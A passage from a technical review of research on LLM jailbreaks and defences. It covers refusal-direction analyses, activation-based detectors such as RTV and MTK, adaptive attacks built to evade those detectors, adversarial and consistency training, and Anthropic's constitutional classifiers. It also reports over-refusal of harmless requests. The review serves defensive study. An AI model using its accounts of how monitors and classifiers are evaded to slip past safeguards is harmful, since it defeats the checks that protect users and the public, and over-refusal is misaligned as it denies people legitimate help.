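Ball and colleagues then took jailbreaks that had succeeded and subtracted a jailbreak vector from the activations while the model answered. Depending on the vector and the model, 0–14% of the jailbreaks still worked on average, compared with 57–71% after subtracting a random vector of the same length. Subtracting the vector for unreadable suffixes also stopped jailbreaks written in ordinary sentences, so very different texts seem to share some of their effect.

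Part of that effect is to make the request register as less harmful. In Vicuna 13B, 2% of the jailbreaks still worked after Ball and colleagues subtracted the complete jailbreak vectors, compared with 48% when they first removed the harmfulness direction from those vectors. In MPT 7B, the figures were 5% and 7%, so most of the shared effect in that model must be something else. The jailbreak types that most reduced the request's apparent harmfulness were also not the most successful.

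Jailbreaks that all move in the same direction, away from plainly harmful requests, could still stop short of the harmless prompts, land among them or go past them. Ball and colleagues also left out Base64 and a similar encoding, which are among the jailbreaks most likely to fall outside what safety training covered.

*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) found much less in common between attacks. The researchers collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts by applying 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict whether an attempt would succeed from the activations of five open models at the end of the prompt. On new attempts with familiar methods, the probes were right more than 80% of the time in three models and at least 70% in the other two, compared with 50% for guessing.

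Kirch and colleagues then left one type of attack out of the training data and tested the probe on it. Average accuracy was between 41% and 79%, depending on the model and the kind of probe. The best results came from Ministral 8B, which has no explicit safety tuning. No average for the other four models was above 64%. They conclude that different jailbreak methods exploit different features.

This result conflicts less with Ball and colleagues' than it seems to. If successful and failed attempts both move the activations in the shared direction, that direction doesn't help a probe tell them apart. Moving in that direction could still be necessary for success, in which case reversing the movement would stop many attacks.

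Kirch and colleagues also used their probes to push activations towards values that the probes associate with failed attacks. Using a linear probe, which reads a single direction, cut harmful answers to plain requests from an average of 21% to 15%. Using a small neural network cut them to 5%. The features that matter for success therefore probably don't all lie along one direction, which is a problem for any detector that measures only one.

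### When the model starts to answer

The studies so far take activations from the prompt. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, also follow them while the model writes its answer. They found that the activations for jailbreak prompts start slightly towards the harmful side, mixed in with those for harmless prompts, and then drift towards the harmful region during the answer. The drift began almost immediately in Vicuna 7B but took more than 37 tokens in Llama 2 7B.

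One explanation is that an attacker can disguise a request, but a useful answer has to contain the harmful content. With a cipher, for example, the model must decode the request before it can answer. Liu and colleagues' detector scores each token by its Mahalanobis distance from harmless prompts minus its distance from harmful ones. If the score stays high for several tokens, a language model checks the conversation and either stops the answer or lets it continue. Across four models, this method reduced the average success rate of cipher attacks from 29% to 14%.

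The detector flags activations that resemble those of harmful prompts. Such activations are common in any collection of prompts that includes plain harmful requests, so the detector's success is not evidence that jailbreaks end up where data are sparse.

### Representation Trajectory Verification

Derya and Sunar's detector, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), does look for sparse regions. It works as follows:

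1. Compute the refusal direction at layers 18, 25 and 32 from 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts.
2. For a new prompt, measure the alignment of the last five tokens with the refusal direction at each of these layers. This gives 15 numbers.
3. Compute the Mahalanobis distance, introduced earlier for image detectors, from these 15 numbers to the average for harmless prompts and to the average for harmful ones.
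4. Keep the smaller distance, and flag the prompt if it is above a threshold that about 5% of ordinary prompts exceed.

RTV deliberately lets plain harmful requests through, since the model should refuse those by itself. Suppose we use one of the 15 numbers, which averages 0.10 for harmless prompts with a standard deviation of 0.03, and −0.20 for harmful ones with a standard deviation of 0.05. A jailbreak at −0.02 is 4 standard deviations from the harmless average and 3.6 from the harmful one, so its score is 3.6. A classifier with a single cutoff would have to put it in one group or the other, but RTV can flag it as fitting neither.

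In the real test, the median score was 2.7 for both harmless and harmful prompts and 7.1 for the researchers' own suffix attack. The AUROC was 0.99. RTV caught all 164 attacks at a target false alarm rate of 5%, and 81% of them at 1%. Of the three layers, layer 18 caught 98% of the attacks by itself, while layer 25 caught only 69%.

RTV uses no jailbreaks for calibration, so it can also be tested fairly on other people's attacks. Derya and Sunar used 50 prompts of each type.

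| Attack text | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Zulu translation | 100% |
| Base64 | 100% |
| Jailbreaks collected from the internet | 96% |
| Standard optimised suffix | 88% |
| Readable prompt found by automated search | 72% |
| Prompt refined by another language model | 58% |

RTV's perfect scores for Zulu and Base64 may overstate how well it detects jailbreaks. It learned what is normal from ordinary English instructions, and the harmless prompts in the test came from the same collection. The test therefore doesn't show whether RTV would also flag a harmless question in Zulu.

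The two lowest rates are for attacks that use fluent text. Derya and Sunar say that prompts refined by another model have activations close to those of harmless prompts, so their results support different explanations for different attacks. But RTV caught nearly all of the jailbreaks collected from the internet, which are also readable.

Attackers who knew about earlier activation monitors, including ones based on the Mahalanobis distance, defeated them. Derya and Sunar therefore designed two attacks with full knowledge of RTV. The better one got a harmful answer without being flagged for 7 of 100 requests. It took an average of 515 search steps per request, 13 times as many as their attack on an earlier detector. Most runs reached the 600-step limit, so a longer search might have succeeded more often.

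They attribute this resistance to a conflict between the attacker's two aims, getting past refusal and matching the activations of harmless prompts. It isn't obvious why these aims should conflict, since the model doesn't refuse harmless prompts. Perhaps it is hard to match all 15 numbers at once.

A more basic reason to doubt the 7% figure is that the printed formula for these attacks rewards a prompt for being far from harmless prompts, although the text describes the opposite. If the experiments followed the formula, the attacks weren't optimized to look harmless, and RTV hasn't been tested against a strong informed attacker. All the tests also used a single model.

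### Manifold Trajectory Kinetics

Zhang and colleagues' detector, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), replaces distances with ranks. It has a reference collection of 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts, and processes each new prompt as follows:

1. At each layer, sort the 1,600 reference prompts by how close their activations are to those of the new prompt.
2. Find the ten closest harmless prompts and average their positions in the list.
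3. Put the averages for all the layers in order. A model with 32 layers gives 32 numbers.
4. Give these numbers to an isolation forest, a method that repeatedly splits data at random values and treats a point as unusual if a few splits are enough to separate it from the rest. The forest learns only from harmless prompts.

If the ten closest reference prompts are all harmless, their positions are 1 to 10 and the average is 5.5. If the 40 closest are harmful and the next ten are harmless, the harmless prompts' positions are 41 to 50 and the average is 45.5. A harmless prompt should have a low average at every layer, while a jailbreak should have a high average at some layers because it still contains a harmful request.

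Zhang and colleagues tested MTK on ten kinds of attack and four open models. Its average AUROC on each model was between 0.92 and 0.95. For prompts refined by another language model, which RTV often missed, MTK's AUROC was at least 0.92 on every model.

One possible problem is that all the attacks were built from requests in AdvBench, a public collection that also supplied some of the harmful reference prompts. A jailbreak could then be close to a harmful reference prompt because both come from the same or a similar request. Results were broadly similar with harmful reference prompts from two other collections, so this overlap probably isn't the main reason MTK works.

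They also compared MTK with four other detectors, testing each against an attack designed with knowledge of that detector. False alarm rates on ordinary prompts were between 3% and 9%.

| Detector | What it examines | Detection, Llama 2 7B | Detection, Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | Alignment with a refusal vector | 4% | 0% |
| SaP | Whether activations lie in a learned safe region | 0% | 0% |
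| HSF | Last-layer activations, using a small classifier | 28% | 0% |
| GradSafe | Gradients | 12% | 0% |
| MTK | Ranks of harmless neighbours | 76% | 85% |

HiddenDetect's result matters for RTV too, because both measure alignment with refusal. Unlike RTV, HiddenDetect gets its vector from typical refusal words, looks only at the last token, and adds up the alignments without checking whether their pattern is normal. But its failure shows that alignment with refusal, by itself, isn't hard to fake.

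Against MTK, the attack on Llama 2 got harmful answers 72% of the time. Zhang and colleagues calculated that 17% of attempts both succeeded and escaped detection, compared with 13% on Vicuna. They tried 27 versions of the attack on Llama 2, with detection rates from 29% to 100%. The version that MTK detected least often also rarely worked, and no version succeeded undetected more than 19% of the time.

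These figures aren't directly comparable with RTV's 7%, because the models, attacks and judges were different. They are also rates for single attempts. If an attacker could make five independent attempts, each with a 17% chance of succeeding undetected, the chance that at least one would do so is 61%. The other attempts would probably trigger some alarms, so the defence would depend on whether the operator acts on them.

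Some of MTK's resistance may also come from the lack of a usable gradient, since ranks change in jumps. The same problem made several image defences look stronger than they were. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks might keep a jailbreak's activations close to those of harmless prompts at every layer.

MTK uses the order of a prompt's neighbours, so despite its name it doesn't measure how far the prompt is from the data manifold. A prompt whose closest harmless neighbours are at a distance of 50 and whose closest harmful one is at 51 gets the same rank as one with distances of 0.50 and 0.51. A prompt far from everything in the collection can therefore look normal. MTK detects jailbreaks because they resemble harmful requests at some layers, so its results give little support to the idea that jailbreaks lie in empty regions.

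### Harmless prompts that sound alarming

A shop owner might ask which shoplifting methods to watch for. This question resembles a harmful request, and a detector set to flag 5% of ordinary prompts may flag far more than 5% of questions like it.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with prompts from OR-Bench, a large collection of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged about 5% of ordinary instructions, then measured how often it flagged the OR-Bench prompts. MTK flagged 2%, and the other seven detectors flagged between 3% and 55%. The highest rate came from a detector that uses another language model to judge the prompt, so reading the text doesn't by itself prevent false alarms.

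MTK's false alarm rate was low partly because 200 of its 800 harmless reference prompts came from OR-Bench. Zhang and colleagues gave the other detectors similar examples, which lowered their false alarm rates to between 1% and 27% but often reduced detection too. For SaP, false alarms fell from 3% to 1%, while detection fell from 73% to 41%. Testing MTK without its OR-Bench examples would show how much they lower its false alarm rate.

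Derya and Sunar tested RTV's false alarms on ordinary instructions and plain harmful requests. At the 5% setting, it flagged 7% of the instructions and 3% of the harmful requests. Harmless prompts with alarming words could cause more false alarms. For example, if a question about preventing shoplifting has a refusal alignment between those of harmless and harmful prompts, it falls in the region that RTV treats as suspicious.

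Liu and colleagues' results show that a distance score can raise many false alarms on such prompts. They tested it on 200 ordinary instructions and 250 questions from XSTest, another collection of alarming but safe prompts. Used alone, the distance score increased the false alarm rate by 18.4 percentage points over that of the unprotected model. When a language model checked each alarm, the increase was only 1.0 point. The distance score triggered this check an average of 0.06 times per ordinary instruction and 0.47 times per XSTest question.

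### When attacks are rare

Even a false alarm rate of 5% is high if few prompts are attacks. Suppose a detector catches 95% of jailbreaks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless prompts. If a service receives a million prompts and 100 of them are jailbreaks, the detector catches 95 jailbreaks but also flags 49,995 harmless prompts, so only about one flag in 527 is correct.

The obvious remedy is to raise the threshold. Zhang and colleagues measured MTK's detection of optimised suffixes at several false alarm rates, and the table applies three of those rates to the same million prompts.

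| False alarm rate | Jailbreaks caught out of 100 | Harmless prompts flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93 | 49,995 | 1 in 539 |
| 1% | 74 | 9,999 | 1 in 136 |
| 0.1% | 19 | About 1,000 | 1 in 54 |

At the strictest setting, the detector catches only a fifth of the attacks, and almost all of its flags are still wrong. Two other detectors in the same test did worse, catching 12% and 3% of attacks at that setting. The published test of RTV has only 200 ordinary prompts, which is too few to tell how it compares. A false alarm rate of 1% would be two prompts, and a rate of 0.1% can't be measured.

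A detector like this can't reasonably block every prompt it flags, but it could select prompts for a check that takes more compute, as Liu and colleagues' detector does. Suppose a second model clears 99% of the 49,995 flagged harmless prompts and confirms 95% of the 95 flagged jailbreaks. That leaves about 500 false alarms and 90 jailbreaks, so about 15% of the remaining flags are correct. The real figure would probably be lower, because both stages can wrongly flag a harmless question about poisons or weapons.

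## What happens when training fills the gaps

If jailbreaks succeed because safety training lacked certain examples, the jailbreaks should fail once those examples are added. Almost any extra refusal training makes a model refuse more often, so a fair test also needs a comparison with other refusal training. The experiment with past-tense refusals did not include one. In the most informative experiments, researchers give copies of one model different kinds of extra training and then run the same attacks on each.

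### Adversarial training on a language model

Adversarial training for images uses altered copies of the training pictures. For a language model, searching for the worst possible tokens is slow, so recent methods alter the vectors that the model looks up for each token, called embeddings. Training alternates between an attack step, which finds a harmful change δ to the embeddings of a prompt *x*, and a correction step, which adjusts the model's weights to undo the harm. Hu and colleagues use

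loss = log P(*y* | *x* + δ) − log P(refusal | *x* + δ)

where *y* is a harmful answer. Suppose the log probabilities are −60 for the harmful answer and −10 for the refusal, so the loss is −50. The attack step might find a δ that changes them to −20 and −25, which raises the loss to 5. The correction step then lowers the loss at that altered point, so that the refusal becomes more probable there. A separate penalty keeps the model's answers to ordinary conversations close to what they were before.

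The altered embeddings usually don't match real tokens, so the model trains on inputs nobody could type. The method fills in the space around each training prompt, like the balls that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell drew around training images. It doesn't add requests missing from the training set.

### Risk on the training set and risk over all prompts

Let ℓ(*x*, *y*; θ) be the highest loss that the attack step can reach from prompt *x* when the model has weights θ. Adversarial training minimises the empirical risk, which averages this loss over a fixed dataset *D*:

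*R*_emp(θ) = average of ℓ(*x*, *y*; θ) over the pairs (*x*, *y*) in *D*

Developers actually want a low population risk, which averages the same loss over the true distribution of language, *q*:

*R*_pop(θ) = average of ℓ(*x*, *y*; θ) over pairs (*x*, *y*) drawn from *q*

Suppose a model refuses every altered version of its 100 training requests but answers the 30% of natural harmful requests that are unlike any of them. If each failure counts as a loss of 1, the empirical risk is 0 and the population risk is 0.3. A stronger attack step wouldn't reveal the problem, because the search always starts from a prompt in *D*.

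Hu and colleagues therefore replace the fixed prompts with ones generated by a diffusion language model. It models the prompt and the answer together, while most language models only predict an answer from a prompt. This lets it supply varied prompts that might naturally come before a given harmful answer.

They prove that the risk on generated prompts, *R*_diff, is close to the population risk if the generator is accurate. If the loss always lies between −*M* and *M*, and the generator's prompts for a harmful answer differ from the true ones by at most ε on average, then

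|*R*_pop(θ) − *R*_diff(θ)| ≤ 2*M*ε

Here ε is a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of prompts. If 5% of the real prompts for some answer are in Hausa and the generator never produces Hausa prompts, the distance for that answer is at least 0.05. With *M* = 1 and ε = 0.05, the two risks differ by at most 0.1.

The theorem gives limited assurance about the trained models. It covers only harmful answers, not false refusals, and Hu and colleagues don't measure ε. Their training also departs from the theorem's assumptions. The theorem concerns an average over everything the generator might write, but the researchers trained the main models on 16 prompts per harmful behavior, picked from 1,000 candidates because they worked best. Unreadable suffixes have almost no probability under *q*, so a model could have a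 very low population risk and still fail on all of them.

### Two kinds of training, two kinds of attack

Hu and colleagues tested copies of Llama 3 8B on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. The table shows the share of these requests that got a harmful answer under each type of attack. The last column shows the share of XSTest's harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the model answered.

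| Extra training | Optimised suffix | Prompt refined by another model | Random typing changes | Fluent generated prompts | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46% |
| Fluent prompts | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 54% |
| Both | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46% |
| MixAT, the next best method | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 46% |

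Training on perturbed embeddings eliminated the attacks that use random typing changes but barely affected the fluent prompts. Training on fluent prompts did the reverse. If both attacks exploited the same weakness, training against one should have given much more protection against the other. The results are consistent with two separate weaknesses, one very close to each training prompt and one among the natural requests that lie between training prompts. These would correspond, respectively, to the attack step's worst case and the choice of starting prompts.

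MixAT trains on both perturbed embeddings and attack text found by search. Adding more of this attack text still left the model vulnerable to fluent prompts on 77% of requests, so the content of the added examples seems to matter.

The fluent prompts that Hu and colleagues produced against Llama 3 8B also worked on five other models considerably more often than optimised suffixes or random typing changes did. They attribute this to developers training different models on much of the same text. Shared gaps in the training data would explain the transfer, but so would a shared conflict between following instructions and refusing.

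The fluent test prompts came from the same method as the fluent training prompts, though for different requests. Some of the fall from 98% to 23% could therefore reflect the model learning that method's style. Random typing changes look much less like perturbed embeddings, so the 0% in that column is better evidence that the training generalises.

Prompts refined by another model don't fit the division as well. Either kind of training alone reduced their success rate to 13%, and both together reduced it to 8%. These attacks may rely on both weaknesses, or almost any extra refusal training may weaken them.

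The random test also used 1,000 altered copies of each request and counted the attack as successful if any one of them worked, so a figure of 88% doesn't mean that the model usually complies.

Hu and colleagues use requests in the past tense and in other languages to introduce the problem, but they test neither, so it is still unclear whether generated prompts fill those two gaps.

### The cost in refusals of harmless requests

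The model with both kinds of training answered 46% of the harmless requests, down from 66%, so part of its resistance may come from refusing more. But refusing more can't explain why it resisted attacks better than the model trained only on perturbed embeddings. That model also answered 46% of the harmless requests, and at least one attack still succeeded on 88% of the harmful ones.

Weaker training preserved more of the original compliance. When compliance was close to the original model's, the combined method was about as robust to fluent prompts as earlier methods, which failed on at least 77% of requests in the main comparison. So most of the improvement seems to require more refusals. Scores on general knowledge and science questions hardly changed.

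The combined method did even better on Qwen2.5 14B, where at least one attack succeeded on 18% of requests, compared with 75% under MixAT. But the share of harmless requests the model answered fell from 75% to 46%.

### Which added prompts help

Hu and colleagues also varied the number of fluent training prompts per behavior. Fluent attacks succeeded on 54% of requests when the model trained on one prompt per behavior and on 22% when it trained on 16, as the coverage explanation predicts. But they succeeded on 32% against the main model in the table, which also trained on 16 prompts per behavior, so versions of the same method can differ by about ten points.

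They present this trend as support for their theorem. But drawing more prompts from a generator doesn't make the generator more accurate, so ε stays the same. More prompts instead reduce the error that comes from representing the generator by a small sample.

A second experiment kept the number of prompts at 16 but varied how well they worked as attacks. One model trained on the 16 most effective candidates and another on the 16 least effective. When both models complied equally often with harmless requests, fluent attacks succeeded on 22% of requests to the first model and 61% of requests to the second. Training on a single effective prompt per behavior also did better than training on 16 ineffective ones, with attacks succeeding on 54% of requests.

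This rules out the idea that any extra data would have worked, but it is harder to interpret as evidence about distance from the training data. Hu and colleagues conclude that the ineffective prompts lie outside the region where natural attacks are likely. But a prompt could also have failed because it was badly written, or because it was so close to an ordinary harmful request that the model already refused it and had little left to learn from it.

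The selection also makes the argument circular again, because the researchers identified the gaps by finding prompts on which the model failed. They could instead choose training prompts by their distance from the original safety-training examples, without checking which ones jailbreak the model, and test whether training on the more distant ones helps more.

### A defence that needed no jailbreak examples

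*AttentionSwitch* (November 2026) reports a result that fits badly with the coverage explanation. Its defence method selects a small number of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, and learns how much to scale each one. The table shows the method's results with different harmful training examples.

| Harmful examples in training | Attacks rejected | Harmless requests wrongly refused |
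|---|---|---|
| Plain requests only | 96.4% | 10.3% |
| Jailbreaks written by people only | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Optimised suffixes only | 97.2% | 11.4% |
| All three | 96.6% | 10.1% |

The model in the first row was given no jailbreaks during this training, yet it rejected almost the same share of attacks as the one trained on all three types. If each type of jailbreak succeeded because its own examples were missing, training on plain requests shouldn't have worked almost as well.

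The result agrees better with what Aziz and colleagues found for rare languages, where models detected harm, but too weakly to refuse. Strengthening an existing response may not require examples of every kind of prompt that should trigger it. Still, someone has to find the right strength from data, and the mistaken refusals show that the strength chosen isn't exact.

Coverage can also mean the range of answers that training elicits. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that adversarial training usually provokes the same few kinds of harmful answer because researchers choose the target in advance. Its method pushes the model's activations in varied directions without a target. The paper reports that the wider range of harmful behavior this produces during training improves resistance to jailbreaks.

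### Consistency training

Consistency training uses pairs of prompts that should get the same response. For jailbreaks, one prompt is a plain harmful request that the model already refuses, and the other wraps it in a role-play or a scenario. The older version trains the model to respond to the wrapped request with the refusal it gave to the plain one.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, let the model write its own answer to the wrapped prompt instead. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, reads the plain request and scores each token of that answer. For token *y*ₜ, the score is

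δₜ = log P_model(*y*ₜ | wrapped prompt, earlier tokens) − log P_teacher(*y*ₜ | plain request, earlier tokens)

Training lowers the average of these differences. Suppose the model begins its answer with "Sure", to which it gives a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives 0.01. The difference is ln 60, or about 4.1, so training makes "Sure" less probable. If the model instead begins with "Sorry", to which it gives 0.2 and the teacher gives 0.9, the difference is about −1.5, so training makes "Sorry" more probable.

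Because the model writes the answers, it also trains on the partial answers it produces. Qi and colleagues found that ordinary refusal training lacks such examples. But the teacher may give poor guidance on them, since a teacher with only shallow refusal training could itself continue a harmful answer once one has begun.

Han and colleagues trained three models on just 100 harmful requests and their role-play versions. The success rate of a fixed set of role-play jailbreaks for other requests fell from 32–38% to 0–4% with either method. They then trained a separate attacker model against each defended model and gave it up to 40 attempts on each of 83 new requests. The table gives the attackers' success rates and the defended models' scores on graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and mathematics problems (MATH-500).

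| Model | Training | Adaptive attack success | Science | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 95% | 41% | 89% |
| | Older method | 17% | 39% | 88% |
| | New method | 0% | 43% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 100% | 57% | 81% |
| | Older method | 12% | 17% | 57% |
| | New method | 1% | 38% | 59% |
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 94% | 63% | 91% |
| | Older method | 0% | 4% | 7% |
| | New method | 0% | 58% | 88% |

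The two methods used the same type of prompt pairs, so prompt coverage can't explain the difference between them on the Qwen models. What the model learned from each prompt also mattered. Both methods succeeded with 100 pairs, which suggests that role-play isn't a huge number of separate gaps that each need their own examples.

The older method's perfect result on gpt-oss-20b means very little, because the resulting model solves only 7% of mathematics problems and has mostly stopped working. The new method preserved ability much better there. But on Qwen3-8B it lowered scores by 19 points in science and 22 in mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with the "minimal" degradation in the paper's title.

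The attacker started from examples of role-play jailbreaks, the same type the models had trained on, so these results don't establish that the models resist rare languages, encodings or unreadable suffixes. With 83 requests, a measured rate of 0% is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

### Classifiers trained on synthetic data

Developers can also train a separate system on the missing examples to check prompts and the model's answers. Anthropic took this approach after preliminary experiments in which fine-tuning the model on successful attacks didn't reliably generalise, for example from ordinary text to code. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first such system, which focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

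The researchers begin with a constitution, a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers for each category. To widen coverage, the researchers translate and paraphrase these examples, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and combine several of these changes. Another model generates further attacks. The researchers also train the classifiers on large collections of harmless text so that they learn what to let through.

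One classifier checks the prompt, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. Like the density detectors, these classifiers leave the model unchanged, but they learn to recognise harmful content rather than unusual input. A harmless question in a rare language should therefore pass if their training data included enough such questions.

About 183 active participants in a bug-bounty programme spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break an early version. None found a universal jailbreak, a strategy that works on most requests in a domain. But this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable.

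Sharma and colleagues then expanded the list of harmless content and retrained the classifiers on a constitution about chemical weapons. On automatically generated attacks, including types absent from the training data, the jailbreak success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. The refusal rate on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which Anthropic describes as not statistically significant. Running the classifiers increased the compute required by 23.7%.

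The researchers also varied the training data directly. At a fixed false alarm rate, the classifiers caught more attacks when they trained on more examples, and generally when the examples included more kinds of rewriting. These results and the classifiers' good performance on new types of attack support the claim that wider coverage helps. But larger classifiers also did better, so coverage was not the only limit.

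The classifier that checks answers also helps explain the result for new attacks, because it did better on them than on familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues point out that an unfamiliar prompt doesn't necessarily produce an unfamiliar answer, and that some of the new attacks damaged the model's answers in ways that made them look more suspicious. It may be easier for training data to cover the range of dangerous answers than the range of prompts that ask for them.

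Like Hu and colleagues, they found that the quality of examples matters. They warn that low-quality attacks can make a classifier worse, and recommend checking that each generated attack gets a harmful answer from a model without safety training.

The most successful bounty submissions mostly reworded requests to sound innocent or produced very long answers that scored well under the grading rules. Well-known jailbreaks that keep the harmful intent explicit were absent. On a sample of prompts from the programme, attacks succeeded 16% of the time against a model without safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding the prompt classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The 16% rate was so low probably because the rewording had often changed what the prompt asked for.

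### The 2026 classifiers

A bug bounty turned up one universal jailbreak against the first-generation classifiers, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) also found two general weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through a longer harmless text, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent when read without the prompt.

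The researchers changed the classifier to read the answer together with the prompt, although more data could in principle have covered these cases too. They used their standard prompt classifier, without special training for this purpose, and the rate of serious vulnerabilities fell by about half. The information needed to recognise these attacks had been split between two classifiers, so the weakness came from the design as well as from any gap in the training examples.

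Reading everything together takes more compute, so later versions work in stages. In the final system, a linear probe on the model's activations screens every conversation and sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The decision for those conversations depends on both scores. The table compares the four systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

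| System | Computing cost relative to first row | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of prompt and answer | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Prompt and answer together | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 28% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The cost clearly fell. According to Anthropic, the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.0. The improvement in robustness is less certain, because the final figure comes from a single vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the rate in the first row, we would expect 3.7 vulnerabilities in that many attempts, but would still have about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The teams also attacked different models, and the test questions changed.

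No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,736 hours. Participants in the bounty programme for the two-stage system without the probe had not found one either, but experts outside the programme then found several, using automated tools and considerable effort.

A refusal rate of 0.05% is far below the false alarm rates of the activation detectors. Out of a million ordinary conversations, the system would refuse about 500. But the system covers only a few dangerous subjects, and most conversations have nothing to do with them. The rate is higher among people who ask about chemistry or biology. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in refusals for chemistry questions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms.

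Developers also keep filling gaps after attackers find them. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) describes a new classifier that blocks, in over 99% of cases, a jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. That figure applies only to a known technique, and the next attack may be different.

Anthropic has since added a check that depends less on anticipating attacks. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes how Claude gives a short safety assessment of each conversation after it responds. At a false alarm rate of 1%, these assessments flag 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful. Since June, they have also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.
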